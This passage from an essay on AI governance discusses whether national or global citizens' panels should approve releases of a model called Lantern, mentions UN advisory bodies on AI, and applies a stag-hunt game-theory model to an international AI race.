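An American panel would make choices for people in other countries who had no chance of being selected. Suppose half of the likely attacks with Lantern would hit foreign hospitals. If the panel ignored those, forecaster A's estimate would fall from 1.5% to 0.75%, and the panel would approve a release that the full estimate should have led it to refuse. American officials might do the same, so the objection applies to any national decision. The law could at least require both officials and panels to count foreign deaths.

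Existing international bodies on AI only advise and discuss. In August 2025 the United Nations set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel to assess evidence on AI, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants to add community assemblies and global deliberation to this system. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, reported that organisers were already setting up a global assembly, though it would start with climate change.

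The harder problem is that one country can block a model but can't stop another from releasing a similar one. Landemore and Tang compare this to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare, because the stag will escape if anyone else leaves first.

Suppose two governments each gain 10 if both slow down. A government that races gains 4 whatever its rival does, and one that slows down alone gains nothing. If a government thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, it expects to gain 10p from slowing down and 4 from racing, so it should slow down if p is above 40%. A witness trusted by both governments could raise p above 40% without forcing either to act.

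The argument fails if a government gains more by racing while its rival slows down than by joining a shared slowdown. If racing alone is worth 12, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and trust makes no difference. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead, because an unsafe race could ruin the winner too. Trump seems to disagree. Hendrix quotes him as saying in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". A global assembly might change how voters see those payoffs, but if Trump and his Chinese counterpart both believe that the winner takes everything, a credible witness would not be enough to make them stop.
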